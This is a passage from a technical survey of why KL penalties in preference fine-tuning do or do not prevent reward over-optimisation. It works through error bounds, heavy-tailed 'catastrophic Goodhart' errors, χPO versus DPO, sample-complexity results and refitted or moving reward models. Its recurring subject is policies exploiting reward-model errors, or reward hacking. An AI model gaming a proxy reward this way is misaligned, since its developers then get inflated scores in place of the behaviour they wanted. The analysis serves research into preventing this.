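E_π[e] − ē ≤ (1/s) · {KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(s(e − ē))]}.

The last term depends on how large the errors are under the reference, and how often. Call the error sub-Gaussian with constant σ if this logarithm is at most s²σ²/2 for every s, as it would be for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No such σ exists when the errors are heavy-tailed. When it does exist, the bound becomes KL/s + sσ²/2, which is smallest at s = √(2KL)/σ:

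E_π[e] ≤ ē + σ · √(2 · KL(π‖π_ref)).

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves this inequality for the reward, where it limits how much reward any policy can gain at a given divergence. The same proof works for the error. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, has a simpler version that replaces σ with the largest possible size of the centred error. If the error lies in an interval of width b, the inequality holds with σ = b/2.

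In the example the width is 2, so σ = 1. At β = 0.2 the bound is 0.34 and the actual error is 0.03. At β = 0.1 the bound is 3.38, which is uninformative because no error exceeds 2. The smallest σ that satisfies the definition is about 0.47, which lowers the bound at β = 0.1 to 1.58, reasonably close to the actual error of 1.38. Even this σ is more than 20 times the standard deviation of the error under the reference, which is only 0.02, because one large error on a very rare response raises σ but barely affects the standard deviation. If a sample misses that response, σ can't be estimated correctly from it.

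The inequality also connects the error to β. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference does, so β · KL(π‖π_ref) is at most the policy's gain in proxy reward. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian with constant σ_r, this gain is at most σ_r · √(2KL). Combining the two gives √(2KL) ≤ 2σ_r/β, and therefore

E_π[e] ≤ ē + 2σσ_r/β.

For the earlier case of n independent raters, the stability argument bounded the overstatement by 2M²/(nβ). Both this bound and the bound from drift are proportional to 1/β, so finding that a larger β reduces over-optimisation does not favour either explanation. But the stability bound shrinks as n grows, while the bound from drift shrinks with more labels only if they reduce the reward model's errors.

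Mroueh also proposes an explanation for the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. If the proxy increasingly overestimates the true reward as a policy moves away from the reference, then the upper limit on the true gain is the usual square-root term minus a term for the overestimation. This fits the observed curve, but an upper limit cannot show that the reward must fall. In the rare-flaw example at β = 0.1, Mroueh's more general inequality allows the true reward to rise by up to 0.57, but it actually falls by 0.69. By assuming that overestimation grows with drift, Mroueh also assumes most of what needs to be explained.

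### The resemblance to PAC-Bayes bounds

The bound from drift looks very much like a result from learning theory, which may be one reason why the stability explanation seems natural. PAC-Bayes bounds are guarantees for learners that return a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts with one due to Catoni. Let P be a distribution over predictors fixed before seeing the data, called the prior, and suppose that every loss lies between 0 and b. For any positive s fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

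E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R_S] + s · b²/(8n) + [KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)]/s,

where R is a predictor's expected loss on new data and R_S its training loss on n examples.

The distribution Q that minimises the right-hand side is the prior reweighted by exp(−s · R_S), known as the Gibbs posterior. This is the formula for the optimal policy under other names, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also observes:

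| PAC-Bayes | Preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Response |
| Prior P | Reference policy |
| Distribution Q | Policy |
| Training loss R_S | Minus the proxy reward |
| Expected loss R | Minus the true reward |
| s | 1/β |

The proofs also match. Alquier applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the gap R − R_S, and the proof of the bound from drift applies it to r̂ − r\*. This similarity does not by itself show that the KL penalty controls the reward model's error the way a PAC-Bayes penalty controls overfitting.

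Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, the bound on the reward model's error does not include a sample size. In the PAC-Bayes setting, the gap for any one predictor is an average of n independent errors, so it is typically of order 1/√n before the learner chooses anything. The reward model's error on a response is a single fixed number, not an average. Suppose errors span a range of 2, the KL divergence is 5.7 and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 examples and a well-chosen s, the PAC-Bayes bound on the gap is about 0.04. The corresponding bound on the reward model's error is 3.38, and more labels change it only if they change the reward model.

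The resemblance is exact in the earlier case of n independent raters, where r̂ − r\* is an average of n independent errors for each response. Responses can then serve as predictors and raters as examples, and the PAC-Bayes theorem applies directly to the policy. If the raters share a bias, the theorem bounds only the distance from r̂ to their expected rating.

### Errors that every training set shares

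The same division between random and shared errors is possible for any reward model. Let r̂_S be the reward model trained on a set S of comparisons, and π_S the optimal policy for it. Let r̄ be the average of r̂_S over all the training sets of the same size that developers might have drawn. The error on the policy's responses then splits into two parts:

E_{π_S}[r̂_S − r\*] = E_{π_S}[r̂_S − r̄] + E_{π_S}[r̄ − r\*].

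The part with r̂_S − r̄ reflects variation between training sets, and stability does limit it. To see this, draw a second, independent training set S′. Since π_S′ does not depend on S, scoring it with r̂_S gives the same result on average as scoring it with r̄. Exchanging the names of S and S′ and averaging the two versions shows that the variation part is, on average,

½ · E[Σ_y (π_S(y) − π_S′(y)) · (r̂_S(y) − r̂_S′(y))] ≤ E[‖r̂_S − r̂_S′‖²_∞] / (2β).

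The inequality is the earlier bound on how much a change in reward can change the policy. If reward models trained on independent training sets never differed by more than 0.05 on any response, this part of the error would be at most 0.0125 at β = 0.1. The total error in the rare-flaw example is 1.38, so nearly all of it would have to come from r̄ − r\*, the error shared by all the training sets.

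Premise 3 is therefore right about variation between training sets but wrong about the shared error. The KL penalty reduces both. It provides stability by making the policy less sensitive to which comparisons the developers happened to collect. It also limits how far the policy drifts towards responses that every version of the reward model overrates, but this effect is not stability.

Whether more data would remove the shared error depends on how flexible the reward model is. A flexible enough model, trained on enough comparisons, would learn to score the flawed response correctly. A model that cannot fit everything has to make mistakes somewhere, and the example's error of 2 on one response in 10,000 adds only 0.0004 to the average squared error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a problem of this kind,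 caused by the difference between the current policy's responses and those used to train the reward model. It argues that standard training may fail to reach an optimal policy even with unlimited data.

Its remedy is to retrain the reward model in stages, weighting each labelled response by how much more likely the current policy makes it. At β = 0.2 in the example, the flawed response would count about 146 times as much as before, so training would push the reward model to score it correctly. Retraining corrects the shared error, whereas the KL penalty only limits how often the policy produces responses affected by it.

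Experiments with ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, suggest that both kinds of error matter in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models performed similarly on familiar responses but could give very different rewards once a policy had trained against one of them. Training against one model did not reliably raise the reward from another. Uniform stability does not strictly cover this variation, because it comes from the random start rather than the choice of comparisons, but averaging can reduce it. Ensembles did reduce over-optimisation, especially when their members already differed in pretraining.

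Some reward hacking persisted because all the ensemble members made similar mistakes. In the rare-flaw example, an ensemble whose members all scored the flawed response 1 would leave the policy unchanged. Disagreement between members is also a poor guide to where such mistakes lie. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Using that uncertainty to decide which comparisons to label next worked no better than choosing them at random. They partly attributed this to all the members starting from the same pretrained language model.

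## When the KL penalty is too weak: heavy-tailed errors and poor coverage

The KL penalty limits drift only as measured by the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's responses, so a huge ratio adds little if the policy rarely gives the response. Suppose the reference gives some kind of response once in a billion replies, the policy gives it once in a hundred, and the two otherwise behave alike. The density ratio for that kind of response is ten million. Its logarithm, 16.1, is weighted by 0.01, so the KL divergence is only about 0.15. The divergence was roughly the same in the three-response example at β = 1, when the policy had hardly moved and its true reward had improved. The chi-squared divergence, which squares the ratio, is about 50,000 here.

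If the reward model's error on such responses is 2, a policy that gives them 1% of the time inflates its average proxy reward by only 0.02. The hidden ratio is a serious problem when errors on rare responses can be enormous, or when β is small enough for rare responses to become common.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where errors in the proxy reward can be enormous. Let P(t) be the probability that a response from the reference policy has a proxy reward above t. The proxy reward has a heavy tail if, for every positive a, P(t) exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough. They prove that in this case some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

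The proof constructs the policy. Pick a number c and a high threshold t. The policy gives responses that score above t with total probability c/t, and gives all other responses slightly less often to make room. The high-scoring responses then contribute more than c to the average proxy reward. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this bound shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table shows the case P(t) = 1/t³ with c = 10, where the reference's average score is 1.5.

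| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference | Chance of exceeding t, policy | KL(π‖π_ref) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 16.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 16.5 |

The same construction requires a larger KL divergence when the tails are lighter. With an exponential tail, P(t) = e^(−t), the divergence stays close to 10 however high the threshold. With a standard normal score, it is about 500 at t = 100 and keeps growing as t increases.

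To extend the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues reweight whole responses by a factor that depends only on their score, then derive the token probabilities that produce this reweighted distribution. This works because a model writes by adding one token at a time, with no outside source of randomness, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

Such a policy is no better than the reference if the true reward has a light tail under the reference. A small KL divergence then allows only a small change in the average true reward, so all the extra proxy reward comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

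The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise the reward and the divergence together, in which case the true reward might rise too. But a heavy tail also undermines the argument from stability, which assumes that an optimal policy exists. The optimal policy's formula divides by Z(x), the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy, which is infinite for every β when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. The penalised objective then has no maximum, so Hadamard's first condition, existence, fails. A real reward model scores a finite number of possible texts, so an optimum does exist, but if its scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution, a few extreme scores can determine that optimum.

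### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. Suppose that the true reward r\* and the error e = r̂ − r\* both have light tails, that they are independent under the reference, and that r\* has no upper limit. Then the average true reward grows without limit as β falls. The formula for the optimal policy shows why, at least for tails as light as the normal distribution's. It reweights the reference by

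exp(r̂/β) = exp(r\*/β) · exp(e/β),

and if r\* and e are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of r\*. The policy earns exactly as much true reward as it would if developers had trained it on the true reward at the same β. The proxy still overstates that reward, but the true reward never falls.

So over-optimisation does not occur at any β in this case, and the case cannot explain how the penalty would limit it. The case also does not match experiments in which the gold reward fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true reward are not independent in practice, because features that inflate a response's score may also make the response worse.

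Light-tailed errors do not help much unless they are independent of the true reward, r\*. In one of their examples, r\* is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when r\* lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of true reward. Nearly all responses with very high proxy scores are then middling ones that the reward model happened to overrate. However high the cut-off for the proxy score, the average true reward of the responses above it never exceeds 1.

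### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

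Sampling is a poor way to find extreme scores, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling rated highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, and its average reward would be only about 0.026 higher. Selecting the highest-scoring of the chat model's ordinary responses would raise the average reward far more at the same divergence.

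This is fair evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for these two models, though not for reward models in general. A sample of 16,000 would probably miss responses much rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Developers can also remove heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can misrepresent the goal. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

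### What each penalty controls

The KL penalty can also be too weak when rewards are bounded. In the rare-flaw example, an error of 2 on one response in 10,000 was enough to ruin the policy at β = 0.1.

To compare the KL and chi-squared penalties, consider how much a policy can gain from the reward model's errors after subtracting the penalty. Let ē be the average error under the reference. The Donsker–Varadhan formula with s = 1/β gives, for every policy,

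E_π[e] − ē − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ β · log E_ref[exp((e − ē)/β)].

For the chi-squared penalty, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds E_π[e] − ē by √(2χ²) times the standard deviation of the error under the reference. Subtracting β · χ² and choosing the worst possible value of χ² leaves

E_π[e] − ē − β · χ²(π‖π_ref) ≤ Var_ref(e)/(2β).

In the rare-flaw example at β = 0.1, the KL bound is 1.08 and the chi-squared bound is 0.002. The chi-squared bound depends only on the reward model's average squared error, which is small on responses like those in the data if the model is fitted to enough of them. The KL bound depends on the average exponential of the error, which can be large even when the average squared error is tiny. This average is infinite when the error has a heavy tail, so both kinds of failure come from the same term.

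### Coverage of one policy or of all

Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared bound into a guarantee about the true reward. They measure how well the reference's responses cover a policy with

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = 1 + 2χ²(π‖π_ref),

which is the square of the earlier coverage coefficient. In the three-response example, C is 1.4 for a policy that always gives the short answer A, 3.3 for one that always gives the fuller answer B, and 1,000 for one that always gives the padded answer C.

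A learner that uses its reward estimates uncorrected needs data on every response it might choose, because a response with too few labels may get too high a score. Its sample size must therefore grow with the largest C(π) among all candidate policies, a condition called all-policy coverage. Pessimism avoids this by lowering a response's estimated reward when there is little data about it. The sample size then depends only on C(π̃), where the comparator π̃ is any policy we want the learner to match. This weaker condition is called single-policy coverage. If sample size is proportional to C, matching "always B" takes about 300 times as many comparisons under all-policy coverage as under single-policy coverage.

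The KL penalty does not provide this kind of pessimism, because it lets density ratios grow exponentially with 1/β. Theory for offline learning, where the learner cannot collect new labels, often assumes a limit on the density ratios of all policies within some KL divergence of the reference. This is a demanding assumption, since the policy at the start of this section has a divergence of 0.15 and a largest ratio of ten million.

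### A one-line change

Huang and colleagues implement their mix of KL and chi-squared penalties by altering direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the optimal policy. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals β · log z, where z is the density ratio. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives an objective for the policy itself: maximise the average of

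log σ(β · log z_c − β · log z_r),

where z_c and z_r are the density ratios of the chosen and rejected responses.

The new method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, which is the derivative of the mixed penalty. It also clips the difference between the terms for the preferred and rejected responses. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to zero, and its reward then cannot be recovered from the policy. The added z matters most for large ratios. In the earlier example, where the KL penalty let a rare response's density ratio rise to 22,026 at β = 0.1, χPO would let it rise to only about 8.8.

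The main theorem concerns the average true reward J, with no penalty subtracted. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that χPO learns from n comparisons satisfies, for every comparator π̃ and up to a constant factor,

J(π̃) − J(π̂) ≤ V · e^(2R) · √(C(π̃) · L/n) + β · C(π̃) + V² · e^(4R) · L/(βn).

L is log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V bounds the reward differences those policies imply. The first term is sampling error on the comparator's responses. The second is the loss from the pull towards the reference, and the third is over-optimisation, which corresponds to the Var_ref(e)/(2β) above. With the best β, the whole bound is of order √(C(π̃)/n), but finding that β requires knowing C(π̃). A β proportional to 1/√n can be set without knowing C(π̃), but the bound is then of order C(π̃)/√n.

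The factor e^(2R), which is about 7 when R = 1 and 22,000 when R = 5, comes from the Bradley–Terry model, whose labels carry little information when one response is much better than the other. The theorem also assumes that some candidate policy is exactly optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty, so it covers errors due to sparse data but not errors due to a model that cannot represent the true reward. Huang and colleagues also prove that if preferences do not follow any hidden score, no algorithm can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

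### An example where tuning β does not help enough

Huang and colleagues also construct a case where DPO does badly at every β. One prompt has four possible responses. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5, and the reference gives it half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but the learner does not know which is which. The fourth response is common and also has a reward of 0.

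With probability at least 6%, no comparison includes either rare response. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may guess wrong. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, and χPO gives it 0.5% of the time. A single informative comparison could have reversed the guess, so the learned reward is unstable. At this β, the KL penalty is too weak to keep that instability from reaching the policy.

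DPO also makes the safe response, and every other response in the training data, less likely than it was under the reference. Several researchers have observed that DPO can lower the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, and the example shows one way this can happen.

With only this prompt, a β of about 0.15 would nearly solve DPO's problem, so Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt where the safe response is only slightly better than the rest. A β large enough for the first prompt makes the policy give the responses to the second nearly equal probability. The table shows how far each method, after a wrong guess, falls short of always giving the safe response, using the best β for each method and sample size.

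| Comparisons | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00003 |

DPO's shortfall does approach zero, but Huang and colleagues prove that it shrinks no faster than 1/log n, whereas χPO's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. In this example, it does not help to add a term that encourages the policy to imitate the reference's responses, which other researchers had proposed as a form of pessimism.

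### A test on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
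| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage appears when training goes on longer or β is much smaller. At the same β, χPO stayed considerably closer to the reference in KL divergence than DPO did, so part of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, but not that it beats DPO when both are well tuned.

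### Results in favour of the KL penalty

Other theoretical work finds that the KL penalty reduces the number of samples needed for learning. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that choose one response per prompt and receive a noisy score or a preference label. Without a penalty, getting within ε of the best achievable reward generally takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. The paper proves that getting within ε of the best penalised reward takes on the order of 1/(βε) samples, once ε is small enough. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The advantage disappears when ε is as large as β.

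This gain comes from the same curvature that makes the policy stable. A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimum. For small errors e, this shortfall is about Var(e)/(2β), where the variance is taken under the optimal policy. The shortfall therefore depends on the squared error, which shrinks as 1/n, whereas without a penalty it can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks as 1/√n.

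Zhao and colleagues also analyse a learner that collects data in two stages. It first samples from the reference until its reward estimate is accurate to within about β everywhere, and then samples from the policy that is optimal for that estimate. The two stages together need on the order of D²/β² + 1/(βε) samples, where D² measures how much larger the squared error on any response can be than the average under the reference. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this is 20,000, compared with about a million if D² multiplied the second term. After the first stage, no response is more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the relevant policies as under the policy that collects the new data. The new data therefore remove the coverage problem, which the KL penalty alone would not have done.

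A learner that cannot collect fresh data needs some other protection. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) obtains the 1/(βε) rate under single-policy coverage by adding pessimism to the KL penalty. The proof bounds the shortfall by the squared error under a policy partway between the learned and optimal policies. That intermediate policy might favour responses whose rewards the learner overestimates. If no estimate exceeds the true reward, the squared error under the optimal policy is enough to bound the shortfall. The paper also proves that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with the KL penalty.

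With a chi-squared penalty, their learner needs neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. But the optimal policy is different, because the objective now penalises rare responses heavily. The result does not mean that the learner finds good rare responses without data on them.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) determines the rate for a finite set of prompts and responses, apart from logarithmic factors. Let n be the number of samples, and let K be the number of prompts times the number of responses per prompt times the largest density ratio of the optimal policy. With pessimism, the shortfall on the penalised objective is of order K/(βn) when β is above about √(K/n), and of order √(K/n) when β is below it. With K = 100 and n = 10,000, the boundary is at β = 0.1. The shortfall is about 0.01 at β = 1, and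 it stays at about 0.1 for β below 0.1, as it would with no penalty.

Ji and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound for a learner that uses the KL penalty without pessimism. The earlier bound contains an extra factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,026 at β = 0.1. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) studies a forward-KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), and also measures the shortfall on the penalised objective.

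### Penalised reward and true reward

These results and those of Huang and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. The sample sizes below omit constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward model.

| Result | Protection against poor coverage | Shortfall measured on | Samples for a shortfall of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mixed chi-squared penalty | True reward | C(π̃)/ε² |
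| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Fresh data | KL-penalised reward | D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Pessimism | KL-penalised reward | Coverage of the optimal policy/(βε) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Chi-squared penalty | Chi-squared-penalised reward | 1/(βε) |
| Ji and colleagues, 2026 | Pessimism | KL-penalised reward | The smaller of K/(βε) and K/ε² |

A policy can have no shortfall on the penalised objective and still earn a mediocre true reward. In the three-response example at β = 10, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised true reward earns a true reward of 1.32, barely more than the reference's 1.30, although always giving B would earn 2.

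A guarantee for the KL-penalised objective does imply one for the true reward, at a price. If π̂ is within ε of the best penalised reward, it does at least as well as any comparator π̃ on that objective, minus ε. Since the divergence of π̂ from the reference cannot be negative,

J(π̃) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + β · KL(π̃‖π_ref).

Reducing the last term to ε requires β = ε/KL(π̃‖π_ref), which turns the 1/(βε) samples into KL(π̃‖π_ref)/ε², the usual 1/ε² rate. For the policy that always gives B, the divergence is 1.21, so with ε = 0.01 the number of samples rises from 1,000 at β = 0.1 to about 12,000. This rate still requires pessimism or fresh data, because without them the factor exp(1/β) grows very quickly as β shrinks.

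## Why a policy is not an estimator from a fixed class

Proofs that stability implies generalisation apply to a learner that picks an estimator from a fixed class, using data that its choice does not affect. In preference fine-tuning, the policy generates its own training responses, and developers may replace the reward model or the reference policy during training. The KL penalty is also not convex in the network weights, and training uses only an estimate of it. Some of these differences are easy to fix, but others change what a stability theorem can establish.

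### Data that move with the solution

Whether shifting data are a problem depends on what counts as an example. If the examples are prompts and the reward is fixed, the data distribution stays the same as the policy changes, because the average over the policy's responses is part of the loss on each prompt. Li and colleagues' theorem for Boltzmann policies uses this setup. The problem arises with the reward model's examples, because its labelled responses came from an earlier policy and a policy trained on its scores produces different responses.

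Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study feedback of this kind. A bank that predicts a default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on those data, so retraining on them returns the same model.

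In one of their examples, a feature X is 1 or −1, and an outcome occurs with probability ½ + μX + κθX. The model predicts ½ + θX, so κ measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. With squared loss and μ = κ = 0.2, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − κ) = 0.25 and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2κ) ≈ 0.33. Without feedback, the best θ would be 0.2. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value rather than the optimal one.

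Performative stability differs from uniform stability, which limits the effect of replacing one example. A rule that always returns θ = 0 is perfectly uniformly stable, but θ = 0 is not performatively stable here because retraining would change it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under conditions much like those of the classical theory. Suppose moving the parameters by a distance d shifts the data distribution by at most κd. Suppose also the loss is strongly convex with constant γ, and its slope changes by at most H times any change in the parameters or data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between two models by at most κH/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model.

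Without strong convexity, repeated retraining may not converge. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and y is κ times the current model's θ. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever from any start except 0, however small κ is. Adding a penalty of (a/2)θ² changes the next model to −κθ/a, where θ is the current model, within the same limits. The sequence then converges to 0 if a is larger than κ. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that penalising the squared distance from a fixed starting model, which is Tikhonov's penalty with a reference point, makes retraining converge for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. The result is close to optimal if the feedback is weak.

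### A reward model that is refitted

The KL penalty can have the same effect when developers keep refitting the reward model. By the earlier bound, changing the reward by at most Δ on every response changes the policy's probabilities by at most Δ/β in total. A larger β therefore limits how much the data change after each refit.

Suppose the reference policy gives short, medium and long answers in the ratio 100:100:1, and that medium answers have a true reward of 1 and the others 0. The reward model has a single weight w and scores short, medium and long answers 0, w and 2w. In each round, developers collect true rewards for the latest policy's responses, fit w by least squares, and train a new policy from the original reference. The first fit uses the reference's responses.

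| Setting | w in rounds 1 to 4 | True reward in rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, latest scores only | 0.96, 0.91, 0.91, 0.91 | 0.71, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |
| β = 0.1, latest scores only | 0.96, 0.002, 0.96, 0.002 | 0.007, 0.50, 0.007, 0.50 |
| β = 0.1, all scores so far | 0.96, 0.11, 0.23, 0.32 | 0.007, 0.74, 0.83, 0.78 |

At β = 0.1, the first policy produces almost only long answers. The next fit reduces the weight nearly to zero, long answers disappear from the data, and the fit after that restores the original mistake. At β = 1, the process settles almost immediately. So stability helps here, but the benefit is unrelated to the gap between a sample and its distribution.

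Keeping the old data also helps. In the last row, the weight settles at about 0.37 and the true reward at about 0.69, despite the low β. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. If an algorithm is no-regret, meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, then a random mixture of the models it produces is approximately performatively stable, however the data respond to the models. A single stable model may not exist, and finding one when it does can be PPAD-hard, which suggests that no efficient method exists.

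Performative stability is directly relevant to over-optimisation because it can prevent the proxy reward from overstating the true reward on average. If least squares fits a reward model that includes an adjustable constant, the average error on the fitted data is zero, and at a stable point those data are the policy's own responses. Uniform stability does not guarantee this. But adding a constant to every score leaves the policy unchanged, so removing the overstatement does not guarantee a good policy. Moreover, real reward models learn from comparisons, which do not determine the constant.

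The classical theory can still cover refitting one round at a time. Once developers fix the reward model and the reference policy for a round, a fresh set of prompts meets the theory's conditions on the data and the loss. If they reuse prompts that influenced the reward model, replacing one prompt changes the loss as well as the policy, so the proof fails. Even with fresh prompts, each round's guarantee covers only that round's proxy reward, not the cumulative effect of repeated rounds.

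### A reference that moves

Developers may also move the reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point to ProRL, a training method that periodically resets it. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, instead add a second pull, towards the latest policy. If π₀ is the original model and π_t the latest policy, their penalty is

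β · [α · KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_t)],

where α is between 0 and 1. Adding the logarithms shows that this equals, up to a constant, an ordinary KL penalty with a reference proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). A single round is therefore the familiar problem with a different reference, and the stability bound still holds.

The bound weakens over many rounds. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π₀ · exp(k_t · r̂/β), where k₁ = 1 and k_{t+1} = 1 + (1 − α)k_t. This is the optimum of the ordinary objective with a penalty weight of β/k_t. As k_t rises towards 1/α, this effective weight falls towards αβ. When α = 0, the reference is fully reset every round, so k_t = t and the effective weight falls towards zero.

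In the example with the short answer A, the fuller answer B and the padded answer C, four rounds at β = 1 with the reference policy reset each time produce the same policy as a single round at β = 0.25, even though every round is as stable as the first. That policy nearly always gives C, and the average true reward falls from 1.52 after the first round to 0.19.

He and colleagues compared their penalty with standard proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which combines a KL penalty towards π₀ with a limit on how much each update can change the policy. On a helpfulness task, a language model judge preferred standard PPO's responses to π₀'s 81% of the time. This rose to 88% when the second pull replaced the limit on updates, and to 90% when both were used. They report more reward at the same KL divergence from π₀, and argue that the moving reference covers high-reward responses better.

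If optimisation were exact, the last result would be impossible, because every policy in the sequence would be an optimum of the ordinary objective for some β, and ordinary training could reach the same reward at the same divergence. The improvement must therefore come from how real training approaches the optimum.

### Convex in the policy but not in the weights

The KL penalty is strongly convex in the policy's probabilities, but it need not be convex in the network weights, which are what training adjusts. Take a policy with two responses and one weight θ, where the first response has probability σ(θ) and the reference policy is θ = 0. The KL divergence is 0 at θ = 0, 0.60 at θ = 4 and 0.69 at θ = 8. A convex function with the same values at 0 and 8 could be no higher than 0.35 at θ = 4. The penalty curves downwards once the first response's probability passes about 0.82, and it never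 exceeds log 2, or about 0.693. Tikhonov's penalty, θ², would be 0, 16 and 64 at the same three weights.

Guarantees that assume a convex set of policies also do not apply to neural network policies. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, but averaging two networks' output probabilities usually gives probabilities that no network of the same architecture produces. Huang and colleagues note that the existing guarantees for adding an imitation term to DPO rely on this kind of convexity.

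Li and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem for Boltzmann policies, but it requires fixed features, and a language model's features change as it trains.

A more general repair is to study the training algorithm instead of the minimiser. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, do this for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one random example at a time. Imagine two runs on datasets of n examples that differ in just one. At each step, both runs use the same example with probability 1 − 1/n. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, such a step cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n the runs use different examples, and a step of size η can then separate them by at most 2ηL, where L limits the slope of the loss. Adding up the steps gives

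ε_stab ≤ (2L²/n) · (sum of the step sizes).

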